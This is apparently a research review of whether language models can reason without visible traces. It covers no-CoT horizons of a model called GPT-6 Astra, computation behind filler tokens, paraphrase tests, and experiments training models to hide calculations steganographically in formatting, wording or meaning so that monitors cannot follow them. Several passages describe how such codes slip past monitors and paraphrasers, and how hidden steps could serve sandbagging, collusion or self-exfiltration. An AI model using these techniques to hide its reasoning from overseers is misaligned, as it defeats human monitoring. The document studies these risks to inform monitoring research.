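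The critic seems to be right about the method. The raw scores are better evidence of a jump than any time horizon in minutes. The horizon for 80% reliability is also more stable than the one for 50%, at about 1 minute without the imaginary sets and 1.5 minutes with them. So Astra can solve some questions that take people a very long time without writing anything down, but it's reliable only on questions that people answer quickly.

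Even 8 minutes would be well above the earlier trend, on which the horizon would have grown from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to just under 4 by Astra's release. Competition mathematics allows a cleaner estimate, because Astra still gets almost a quarter of those problems wrong. On that set alone, its horizon is about 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. Extending Greenblatt's trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about nine months before Astra, would have given around 7 minutes. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, and contamination could affect the later one.

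The essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* estimates that Astra's general improvement would have produced a result of between 5 and 9 minutes, and treats the rest of the jump as unexplained. One possible cause is Astra's looped layers, although Olson reports in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that OpenAI has limited their use ("Will developers build models that need less written reasoning?").

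### Several facts in a row

A narrower test uses questions that require a chain of facts, each needed to look up the next. The earlier work on two-hop reasoning found that models such as GPT-4o could not combine two separately learned, invented facts without writing out their reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Subramani tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on longer chains of real facts. Subramani wrote 24 questions, asked both models each one at least 20 times, and checked that OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens.

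In one question, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the chain of steps longer by describing Belgrade instead of naming it.

| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 30% | 100% |
| As the national capital furthest down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
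| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

Adding Einstein's birthplace as a step lowered Astra's score by 42 percentage points. Astra can presumably recall such a well-known fact, so the drop looks more like a limit on how many steps it can take without writing them down than a missing fact. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can manage four or five steps when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, while Sol could manage two or three.

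This test is small and informal, and a model may sometimes skip a step through a direct association, as Claude 3.5 Haiku partly did with Dallas and Austin. But it reduces the biggest doubt about the mathematics results. Subramani had suspected that Astra reached 30 minutes because the problems were in its training data, but no longer thought this likely after Astra also did well on questions that nobody had asked before.

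The chains also show that a model's horizon depends heavily on the task. Subramani estimates that the factual questions Astra gets wrong would each take under two minutes for a person who knew the facts, yet Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person half an hour. On a chained lookup task in the larger study, Astra got every question of up to ten steps right. Its horizon on KenKen puzzles is about 15 seconds. Retrieving facts from memory one after another may be unusually hard for a model to do silently. If so, a plan that depends on many remembered facts would need text sooner than a calculation that takes a person equally long.

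### What a few silent minutes could be used for

None of these experiments shows a model hiding anything. Ward and colleagues claim only to have measured how much a model could do unseen, and they note that some models write out reasoning they don't need. They think 3 minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. It's probably not enough for long-term plans to gain power, such as colluding with other copies of the model. They think 25 minutes, by 2030, would allow much more.

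Subramani makes a similar guess, measured in steps. Simple sandbagging might take zero to three steps, sandbagging that survives a determined investigation would take more, and a model copying itself out of a company's servers would take many more. These are guesses about tasks that nobody has broken down into steps. If they are roughly right, Astra can already do the simplest kinds of misbehaviour without writing anything down. As OpenAI notes, a monitor then has only the model's actions to go on, and when a model sandbags, a deliberate failure can look just like a genuine one.

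A model that can solve math problems that take a person half an hour, without writing anything down, may not be able to do half an hour's worth of scheming the same way. A person spends much of that half-hour on false starts and on writing things down, and a model that has seen thousands of similar problems may skip most of it. The closest thing to a direct test in the larger study is a set of open-ended questions on strategic scheming, where Astra scored 85% without a chain of thought and GPT-5.5 scored 36%. That increase is worrying, but there were only 97 questions, and the answers were long enough that the models could have done some reasoning in them.

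For other reasons, the measured horizons are probably too low. Answering at once is unnatural for a reasoning model, so better prompts could raise its scores. Adding meaningless filler also raises scores on some tasks ("Do models compute behind meaningless filler text?"). A model could also write down the innocent parts of a plan and leave only the incriminating parts unwritten. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* compares this to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook but can still use it for train times and the price of eggs. If a model can divide up its work like this, the length of its longest incriminating step matters more than the length of the whole plan.

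### Readings that would shift the balance, and what they cost

More capable models get better at most things, so a no-CoT horizon is more informative when compared with the horizon for models allowed to write out their reasoning. One reader of Ward and colleagues' study suggested publishing the ratio between the two. If the no-CoT horizon goes back to doubling about once a year while the other keeps growing at least twice as fast, hard tasks will still require written reasoning, which would favour trace monitoring. If the next few models from several companies narrow the gap, as Astra appears to have done, that would favour interpretability.

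Retesting Astra on new questions, with measured rather than estimated human times, would help show how much of the jump is real. If the horizon were under 5 minutes, contamination or the choice of questions would explain most of the jump, and the case for trace monitoring would be stronger. A horizon above 15 minutes would strengthen the case for interpretability, especially if the 80% horizon had also risen from about a minute to 5 or more. These thresholds are a matter of judgement. A long horizon on questions about planning and evading oversight would justify a bigger shift towards interpretability than the same horizon in mathematics.

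The runs themselves are cheap. Ward and colleagues say their tests need little computing power because the models write almost nothing. The Astra rerun used about 29,000 questions, each asked once. Assuming an average prompt of 1,000 tokens and a price of $5 per million input tokens, that comes to about $145. Taking eight answers to each question, as Ward's team did for the earlier models, would cost about $1,200. Subramani's test needed only 540 answers from each model.

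Access may be a bigger obstacle than price, because OpenAI says it has no plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning. Outside researchers got around this by choosing low reasoning effort and telling Astra to answer immediately, but a later model might not follow that instruction as reliably.

Long questions are the expensive part. Timing three people on each of a hundred two-hour questions takes 600 hours of skilled work, or $60,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, plus the cost of writing the questions. Without questions that long, nobody can tell whether Astra's horizon is ten minutes or two hours.

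## Do models compute behind meaningless filler text?

DeepSeek V3 does better when a row of dots, numbers or letters comes between the question and the answer, as the questions about Mozart showed. If a model uses these filler tokens to work on the question, no one can follow that work by reading the text.

### How a dot can help

At each dot, attention brings in information from the question, and the layers compute a value that stays in the activations, where later positions can read it.

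Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, used a puzzle that suits this well. In a simplified version, the model has to say whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of 10. Given 3, 8, 7 and 9, a three-layer model could use one dot for each of the six pairs:

| Position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot 1 | 3 + 8 ends in 1 | Needs a 9: found | |
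| Dot 2 | 3 + 7 ends in 0 | Needs a 0: none | |
| Dot 3 | 3 + 9 ends in 2 | Needs an 8: found | |
| Dot 4 | 8 + 7 ends in 5 | Needs a 5: none | |
| Dot 5 | 8 + 9 ends in 7 | Needs a 3: found | |
| Dot 6 | 7 + 9 ends in 6 | Needs a 4: none | |
| Answer | | | Some dot found a match: yes |

The model processes all six dots at the same time. A list of five numbers has ten pairs and would need ten dots, but three layers would still be enough.

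The ten-step squaring calculation from earlier can't be split up like this. Its second step needs the result of the first, 37, which isn't available until the end of layer 1, so the second step can't start before layer 2 at any dot.

Pfau and colleagues conclude that a transformer given filler dots can still solve only problems that a shallow circuit can solve, but that the dots probably let it solve more of them. For example, a list of n numbers contains on the order of n³ triples, while one layer of attention compares only pairs of positions, of which there are about n².

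### From no effect to a small one

Two 2023 studies that Pfau and colleagues review found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on question-answering and mathematics benchmarks with filler than without it. Those results didn't show whether transformers can't use filler or these models just hadn't learned to.

Pfau and colleagues trained very small transformers, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a harder version of the three-number puzzle. On lists of 12, models with filler dots got every answer right. Models without dots scored 66%, close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as long.

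To learn this, the models needed training examples of two kinds. Half had dots, and the other half had written working that listed the sum of every pair. These sums don't depend on each other, so a model can learn to compute them from the text and then do them all at once over the dots. Models that trained only on dots did no better than models without filler. When later lines of the written working depended on earlier ones, models failed to learn to use the dots in eight runs out of nine. Most human reasoning has this step-by-step form, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though they warned against assuming the same of larger ones.

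Some larger models benefit from filler text without any known training to use it. In December 2025, Greenblatt reported that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems it had to answer without written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues cite a later result of Greenblatt's, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

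Greenblatt found a similar effect from repeating the problem, but the reason may be different. A model can attend only to earlier tokens, so it can't take account of the end of a question while processing the beginning. If the question is repeated, the model can use all of it while processing the second copy. Pfau and colleagues tested an extreme case, a puzzle about pairs of numbers in which every digit is shifted by an amount given only in the question's last token. Their small models scored 79% when they answered immediately, 94% when a copy of the numbers, interspersed with dots, came before the answer, and 95% when they wrote out their working. So a model might benefit from repetition even if it can't use a row of dots.

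### Thirteen models, and what the controls caught

The broadest test so far is the one by Baherwani and colleagues, who gave 13 models a thousand problems of each kind and tried 17 sorts of filler, from Fibonacci numbers to the names of fruit. The problems were four-digit multiplications, nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, and short programs in which the model had to count the variables. Each prompt began with ten solved examples that contained the same filler. Most of the leading models got nearly all the variable-counting problems right anyway, so the comparison between models uses the other two tasks, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of the results:

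| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5%, 40.2% | 61.0%, 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

The largest gain in any of the experiments was 13 percentage points. GPT-5.5 could hardly improve, because it already scored above 98% on both tasks without filler.

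Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic when asked to count before answering, but that figure is probably an artefact. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of those replies, and the researchers discarded them. The remaining problems were probably easier, because a model is more likely to reason aloud on hard ones. Opus 4.5 shows how much this can matter. It wrote out its reasoning in about 60% of its replies and scored 67% on the rest. When the researchers supplied the filler and the word "Answer:" themselves, it almost never wrote out its reasoning and scored 57%. The programming interface for Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this fix.

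Another control put the filler before the question, where the model can't use it to work on the question because it hasn't read it yet. Opus 4.5 then gained only 1.6 points in multiplication, compared with 8.9 when the same filler came after the question, and lost 1.6 points in arithmetic. This suggests that Opus 4.5 does some work on the question at the filler positions, but doesn't prove it, because moving the filler also changes the distance between the question and the answer.

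Qwen3-235B's weights are public, so the researchers could test this more directly by blocking attention from the filler to everything before it. In multiplication without solved examples, counting raised the model's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. With attention blocked, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model couldn't have used the filler to work on the question in that case, so the gain may come from the shifts in position and attention mentioned earlier.

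The type of filler also mattered. Some types hurt Qwen3-235B when it had no solved examples but helped when it had ten. The larger Qwen3.5-397B fell from 91% to almost zero when the filler was animal names, because it wrote at length instead of using the short answer format. A poor score with one filler is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use filler at all.

### A hidden rule, and an attempt to train the skill

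Baherwani and colleagues also told Opus 4.5 to multiply as usual but reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd-answer problems on which it followed this rule from 33.5% to 44.5%. Its multiplication was just as accurate as before on the problems it answered with a number. With two more complicated rules, filler made no significant difference. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the odd-number rule, but its accuracy on the other problems fell from 69% to 52%.

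The Opus result shows that a model can use filler for a side task without doing its main task worse. But the side task was tiny. A product is odd only when both factors are odd, so the model could have followed the rule by checking two digits. The rule was also visible in the prompt, and the model had no reason to conceal it.

Attempts to train Qwen3-235B to compute behind filler failed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made the model better at multiplication and led it to strongly favor some fillers over others, but on 10,000 problems it then scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without, a difference well within chance. Training it to imitate Opus 4.5's filler didn't help either, as one might expect, since a copied row of numbers contains no trace of the calculation behind it. This was only one model, and it had little ability to use filler before training, so the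 failure is weak evidence about what a developer could do with a stronger one.

### Reading the values at the dots

Brauer and colleagues studied what happens at the filler positions in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The models had to add to one remembered fact (as in the Mozart example), add two atomic numbers, give a letter from the name of a capital city or element, and solve small systems of equations. The gains were largest on the equations, from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% in Kimi K2, which was given a slightly easier version. On atomic numbers, the gains were only 3 and 8 points, respectively. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained 4 points on letters and nothing on addition.

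The large gain on the equations is consistent with the claim that filler adds no depth. Although the equations form a chain, in which one variable depends on another, the chain has only about four steps, and DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers. The model sometimes solved these problems without dots, and did so more often with them. Perhaps the extra positions help it pick out the relevant definitions, since the problems also include irrelevant variables.

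To see what the model was computing, the researchers used the logit lens, a tool that treats vectors from earlier layers as if they came from the final one, to see which tokens they most resemble. When DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of two elements, one number appeared at the early dots and the other at later dots, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

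A value can be present in the activations without the model using it, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used the values stored at the dots. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored vectors at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The rate was probably low because the model could still read the second question.

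The task with two atomic numbers allowed a more precise test. The lens had detected the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Copying only those 12 moved the ranking 93% as far as copying all 53, while copying the other 41 hardly moved it. These copying results are much better evidence of hidden computation than a higher score, and they answer the doubt raised by the Qwen3-235B result, at least for these tasks and models.

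The researchers then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing the answers. They ran the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network, subtracted each token's average score over all the questions to remove formatting noise, and added up the results. They gave the top 50 tokens to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the question or the reply, and asked it what number or thing the first model had been reasoning about. On problems that the first model had solved, the right value or values were among Sonnet's top two guesses 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the task and model. Taking the top two tokens of the relevant kind, with no second model, worked 35% to 85% of the time.

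The researchers checked whether Sonnet was guessing from general knowledge. When given the token list from a different question, Sonnet was right about 1% of the time. When they replaced the two correct atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, Sonnet's success rate fell from 82% to 39%. The lists still contained the names of elements, which Sonnet presumably converted into atomic numbers to get those answers right. For the equations, which contain only made-up variable names and arbitrary numbers, using Sonnet did not improve on the 82% that the raw tokens gave.

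### Would this happen in ordinary use?

In all these experiments, the researchers either inserted the filler or showed the model examples of it. None of them searched ordinary traces for filler that a model had produced unprompted. Models seem to have only a weak tendency to write filler, even when asked. The two Claude Opus models mostly reasoned in words instead. Kimi K2.5, a later version of Kimi K2 with reasoning training, followed the format in 71% of attempts and usually skipped the dots when it didn't. But when it did write its own filler, its score on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots, and to 46% with 25 counting tokens. So models can produce useful filler themselves, though nobody has yet observed one doing so unprompted.

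A hundred dots in the middle of a trace would be easy for a monitor to flag. Ordinary prose would be harder to spot, because any text between the question and the answer gives the model positions to compute at. A model could write a sensible paragraph about one thing while working on another. (If the choice of words also carried the results, that would be encoded reasoning, covered in "Can models reason in text that readers cannot understand?".)

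Baherwani and colleagues looked for hidden computation by training Qwen3-235B on pairs of school mathematics problems. They rewarded it for answering the second problem, and a monitor penalised any work on the second problem in the reasoning trace for the first. The model learned to write an empty trace for the first problem and still answered the second correctly 96.5% of the time. But replacing the empty trace with a single random token made no difference, so the model wasn't using it for hidden work. It had little reason to, since it could reason openly about the second problem afterwards. A better test would use problems that the model can't solve in the space it has for open reasoning.

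Developers may have a financial reason to add filler themselves, because models process supplied text more cheaply than they write new text, and the filler could raise accuracy. Developers could also train models to use special tokens instead of relying on untrained dots. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes earlier models that learned to use special pause tokens. The paper's own method, the abstract chain of thought mentioned earlier, is closer to encoded reasoning than to a row of dots.

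It is unknown whether filler helps with anything dangerous. The tasks were arithmetic, trivia and small puzzles, and Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains were small compared with those from written reasoning. Filler should help least with long plans in which each move depends on the outcome of the last. It could help more with deciding whether a situation is a test, which may involve weighing many clues at once, but none of these studies tried that.

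### Why the decoding matters more than the gain

A monitor learns nothing about a model's reasoning from dots or from an immediate answer. Filler improves the no-CoT abilities described earlier, usually by a few points and occasionally by thirty. Like other no-CoT scores, a gain from filler is weak evidence on its own of a shift towards latent reasoning.

The decoding results are more useful for deciding where researchers should put their effort. The hidden values were in a predictable place, mostly in the model's own vocabulary, and a simple tool could read them. Filler made DeepSeek V3's hidden addition of atomic numbers easier to read. Without it, the two numbers were fainter and not clearly separated. In Kimi K2.5, two numbers were among the top two numeric tokens 81% of the time, so reasoning training hasn't obviously made such calculations harder to decode.

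This supports more work on interpretability, since it shows a failure of trace monitoring that tools for reading activations can partly compensate for. It gives weaker support for relying on those tools, because Brauer and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names. An intention to deceive may not correspond to any one token, and the logit lens can't detect calculations in directions that don't match the vocabulary. The models also had no reason to hide anything. A model that had learned to spread out its computation, or to make it look like harmless activity, might be much harder to read. Also, only the developer can run the method on a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

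### The cheapest repeat on a new model

A useful repeat needs three tasks with freshly generated problems: systems of equations, four-digit multiplication, and chains of several lengths, such as repeated squaring. Filler may make the model more reliable on short chains but shouldn't let it solve much longer ones. If it does, the model has probably found a parallel shortcut, or the explanation of filler in terms of width is incomplete.

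| What comes with the question | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| The numbers 1 to 100, after the question | Any gain from filler |
| The same numbers, before the question | Gains that don't come from work on the question |
| The same numbers in a scrambled order | Whether an unfamiliar sequence disrupts the model |
| A second copy of the question | The effect of repetition |
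| Written reasoning | How much of the usual benefit filler provides |

The researchers should supply the filler and the start of the answer themselves. If the interface doesn't allow that, they should report how often the model reasons in words, and treat the result as invalid if that happens in more than a few per cent of replies. They should also choose the filler in advance. If they tested 17 kinds and none had a real effect, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be about 58%, assuming the tests were independent.

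If filler changes the outcome on a fifth of the problems, in either direction, a thousand problems per task are enough to measure the gain to within about 3 percentage points. Running all three tasks with ten solved examples in each prompt would cost about $200 at the $5 per million input tokens assumed earlier.

Decoding requires an open-weight model and more hardware. Brauer and colleagues used three or four high-end graphics processors. Renting four for a day would cost $384 at an assumed $4 an hour each. The equations are the best task for decoding because no second model has to interpret the tokens. Dots are better filler than counting, because the digits in counting can be confused with the hidden numbers. The researchers should also copy activations between pairs of questions to check that the model uses what the lens detects.

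A gain of less than 3 points shouldn't change anyone's plans, and neither should a gain that is just as large when the filler comes before the question. If the gain is above 10 points and the lens still finds the hidden variable about 80% of the time, developers have good reason to run this kind of readout alongside their trace monitors. If the gain is that large but the lens finds the variable less than half the time, simple tools are becoming inadequate, and more people should work on better ones.

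## Can models reason in text that readers cannot understand?

A code can carry results from one step to the next, which a row of dots can't, so a model could use a code for long serial calculations that a monitor can't follow.

### Messages, codes and shorthand

Steganographic messaging might help models collude, but the model only hides something it already knows, so the monitor hasn't lost sight of any reasoning.

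When a model reasons in a code, as in the example where "violet" stood for 44, the monitor can't follow its reasoning. The coded text can be obvious gibberish, or it can be part of an innocent-looking answer to some other question, which is called steganographic reasoning.

A model may develop private shorthand without any attempt to hide its reasoning, which Schulz calls linguistic drift. One possible cause is that long traces cost money, so developers could penalise length enough that the model starts using abbreviations only it can expand. Drift is limited because training usually penalises a model for moving far from its earlier way of writing, and because the model still has to give its final answers in ordinary language. However, Schulz points out that the penalty on changes in writing style could make steganography more likely, because it doesn't apply to new meanings hidden in conventional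 sentences.

Codes and shorthand both replace readable reasoning, so they are the ones that matter for dividing effort between traces and activations.

### Rewriting the trace

The simplest check is to have a second model reword the trace without changing its meaning, then let the first model continue from the new version. If the first model relied on a code in the trace's wording or layout, the rewrite should break the code and accuracy should fall.

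Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of problems right with its own trace, 79% with a paraphrase of that trace, and 60% with no trace. The trace adds 20 percentage points, and paraphrasing it loses one of them, or 5% of the benefit.

That 5% may understate how much of the benefit comes from the code. With a different set of 1,500 problems in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.9 points, so the true loss could be anything from zero to almost 4 points, or a fifth of the benefit. Using the same problems in both conditions would reduce the margin of error. The paraphrase may also leave most of the code intact. If it destroyed only a fifth of the encoded information, and accuracy fell in proportion, the code would account for 5 points, or a quarter of the benefit.

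The opposite error is also possible, because a model may do badly with text that doesn't look like its own. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) describes an exploratory version of the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking the model to break its thoughts into blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7%.

### Training on rewritten traces

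To get around this, Anthropic used distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's text. The researchers took 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then took two copies of the base model, from before its reasoning training, and trained one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases. The second copy learned to write in the paraphrased style, so the style no longer interfered with its reasoning. If the original traces had relied on a code that the paraphrases removed, this copy should have done worse than the first.

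The two copies scored almost the same on MATH. Copies trained to give an empty trace, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did badly, so the traces helped through their content and not only by giving the model room to compute. Cutting the traces into chunks made the style of paraphrase less consistent, which led to worse results, especially in smaller models.

The paraphrases weren't perfect. In one published example, Claude correctly works out a cosecant and then writes that it will double-check, but the paraphrase replaces that remark with "This is wrong." Accuracy held up despite such changes, which suggests that the copies could tolerate some errors in content as well as changes in wording.

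This is decent evidence that an early version of one model did not depend on a fragile code for mathematics, but much weaker evidence about other subjects or about models that have since had far more reinforcement learning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic used the method again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and that no other leading developer had publicly reported a test to rule out encoded reasoning.

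Anwar and colleagues, who are critical of the method, tested its main assumption by training a model to use codes in its summaries of loan applications. The model decided each case from its summary alone. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summary couldn't mention, and the finances alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. The model was trained on six codes for nationality: two used formatting, two used wording and two used meaning, such as how favourably the summary framed the facts. With the original summaries, the model made the right decision every time.

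They then rewrote the summaries using a prompt adapted from Anthropic's. Accuracy stayed between 84% and 100% for five of the six codes, but the sixth, which was based on wording, stopped working. A more aggressive prompt lowered accuracy to between 38% and 74% for the four codes based on formatting or wording, but accuracy was still 95% and 100% for the two based on meaning. The aggressive prompt also damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries, in one case by changing a year's expenses to a month's.

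So if paraphrasing doesn't lower accuracy, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived. If accuracy does fall, the paraphrase may have broken a code or just garbled the content. No paraphraser can remove a code based on meaning while keeping the meaning. Paraphrasing also can't remove what Schulz calls alien reasoning, where a model uses concepts that no human has, because a good paraphrase would keep those concepts and readers still wouldn't understand them. But the codes that Anwar and colleagues planted deliberately may be tidier and harder to break than ones that arise by accident in training. Mathematics also leaves less room for signals in the framing than a loan summary does.

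### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require removing the code. Two models try the same question with and without the trace. One, the receiver, is the model that wrote it. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any code the first might be using. Neither may write out reasoning of its own. If the trace helps the receiver much more than the sentinel, it probably contains information that only the receiver can use. The difference between the two gains is the steganographic gap, which can be expressed as a share of the receiver's gain:

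normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain / receiver's gain)

Suppose the trace raises the receiver's score from 60% to 80%, as before, and the sentinel's from 60% to 75%. The gains are 20 and 15 points, so the gap is 5 points and the normalised gap is 5/20, or 0.25. The sentinel therefore misses a quarter of the benefit that the trace gives the model that wrote it.

The measure gave sensible results on codes that the researchers set up themselves. They trained a model to track a series of coin flips using code words, and the normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had none of the words' meanings and 0.29 when it had half of them. In a similar experiment with a simpler code, the gap shrank when they made the sentinel reason for longer, because it began to work out what the words meant. More reasoning can therefore let a monitor break some codes without looking at activations.

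In the loan experiment, the gap was positive for all six codes, including the two that no paraphrase could remove. But one of the largest gaps was partly an artefact of the summaries' style, which was unfamiliar to the sentinel. When the sentinel rewrote those summaries in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. A trace that contains no code can therefore look coded just because the sentinel is weak or misreads it.

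The gap also depends on the question. Using a cipher that scrambles letters but not digits, Anwar and colleagues found almost no gap when the sentinel had to solve a mathematics problem from the trace, but a large one when it had to tell whether the trace mentioned being tested. An auditor will miss the code if they ask about the wrong thing, test a receiver that is sandbagging, or look for an effect before it appears.

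A positive gap doesn't show that the model reasoned in the code, either, because a model that computes a result in its activations and then encodes it in its trace would produce the same gap. Testing for reasoning requires changing the code partway through and seeing whether the later steps change too.

### Reasoning in a cipher

Work from 2025 suggested that models weren't good at reasoning in codes. Anwar and colleagues write that models can reason in simple codes when told to, but do worse as the text gets longer or more complex. Their evidence includes Guo, Sleight and Roger's *All Code, No Thought* (2025), a study of reasoning in ciphered language.

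Newer results agree, at least for prompting. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (September 2026) tested eight models on tracking a ball under one of five cups through ten moves. The models had to write the ball's position after each move in meaningless code words. Only GPT-5.5 did better this way than when it answered immediately.

Training changes this. The researchers fine-tuned six models on examples of a running total written in the same kind of code, and five of the six on the cups task as well. Every time, the models learned to reason in the code within 200 training steps. Reasoning in open gibberish therefore seems easy to learn, and if today's models mostly write in plain English, it isn't because they can't learn to do otherwise. However, gibberish is easy to notice, so a monitor can flag a trace it can't read.

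### Hiding a calculation inside another answer

The rest of the same study covers a harder case, in which the text must also look innocent. Each model answered an ordinary question while secretly doing a second task, and it recorded each intermediate result of that task in details of its answer, mostly the formatting. The ordinary questions came from real chatbot users or from a set of short mathematics problems. The secret task was either the ball and cups or a running total, kept only as its remainder after division by 2 or 3. For comparison, the models also did a plain messaging task, in which the prompt gave them the values to hide.

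The researchers switched off the models' traces and looked for the behaviour in their answers, so that poor control over the traces couldn't explain a failure. A monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for anything that seemed out of place. The researchers counted an answer as covert if it scored 3 or less.

They tried to bring out the behaviour in three ways, starting with prompting. With a description of the code and two worked examples, several of the eight models could hide a message accurately and covertly. Almost none could hide a calculation this way. The models recorded the first few results correctly and then guessed, which suggests they had worked those few out silently and were only copying them into the text. Giving GPT-5.5 up to five examples didn't help.

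The second method was reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open-weight model, with a calculation of only five steps. The model learned messaging within about 100 training steps. After 760 training steps on steganographic reasoning, it recorded 69% of the values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting the model invent its own code didn't help. It learned messaging within 140 training steps, but its accuracy on steganographic reasoning was still below 60% after 280.

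Finally, the researchers fine-tuned models on finished examples, so the models didn't have to discover the behaviour themselves. This often worked, but slowly. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to record 95% of the values correctly.

| Model | Running total: message | Running total: reasoning | Cups: message | Cups: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not in 1,400 |
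| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not in 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not in 21,000 | 1,900 | Not in 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not in 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

A failed run is hard to interpret because a model can learn the skill suddenly. Qwen didn't get any nine-step running total fully right until training step 4,300. Its accuracy was still below 10% at around step 9,500, but above 90% about 900 steps later. Inkling, the largest model, was trained for only 2,000 steps.

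The researchers suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because, in one forward pass, the model must read its last result from the code, do the next step, encode the new result and carry on writing a sensible answer about something else. They didn't test this explanation. If it's right, models that can do more in a single pass should be better at it, which makes GPT-6 Astra an obvious model to test. The researchers ran their prompting experiments in July 2026, before Astra's release.

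The study also casts doubt on an earlier positive result. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a changing state slightly better when told to hide its reasoning in its answer (about 75.5% correct, up from 72.1%). GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so the newer study tested seven models of similar ability and found an improvement in two. About half of that improvement came from the instructions for the code, which happened to explain the hidden task more clearly than the ordinary prompt did. The rest was real, but when the researchers decoded the answers, they didn't find the states the models were supposed to have encoded. Perhaps trying to use a code made the models work through the task one step at a time.

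### The knapsack exception

Models did learn steganographic reasoning when the ordinary question was a knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The prompt was to try a series of random packings and keep the best. Any item could plausibly appear in a random packing, so the model can encode information in its choices without making the answer worse or stranger. The model also has little other work to do while choosing the items.

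With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 kept track of a hidden value through 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. The other eight models in this test failed. With reinforcement learning that rewarded each hidden value, Qwen3.6-35B learned a nine-step version within about twenty training steps.

In ordinary training, nobody would reward the hidden values, so the researchers repeated the run with a reward for the final answer only and the usual penalty for looking suspicious. Qwen3.6-35B stayed at chance. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B was always right by step 30 and had started using the code without being directly rewarded for it. This is the most worrying result in the study, because it suggests that a capable model may start using a hidden trace just because it helps. But the prompt had described the code, so the model didn't have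 to invent it. Its answers also weren't covert by the study's own standard, since the monitor's score averaged 5.2 over the run and was still around 4 when training stopped at step 40.

To check whether the models used the code to calculate, the researchers changed one hidden value and let the model continue. In two successful knapsack runs, 84% and 71% of the later values followed the error, so the models were reading their own code. Results varied more among models that had learned to hide a running total in mathematics answers. Nemotron-3-Super, for example, returned to the correct values more often than it followed the error. Models could generally recover from an error in the first three or four steps, presumably by redoing those steps silently, but not from later ones.

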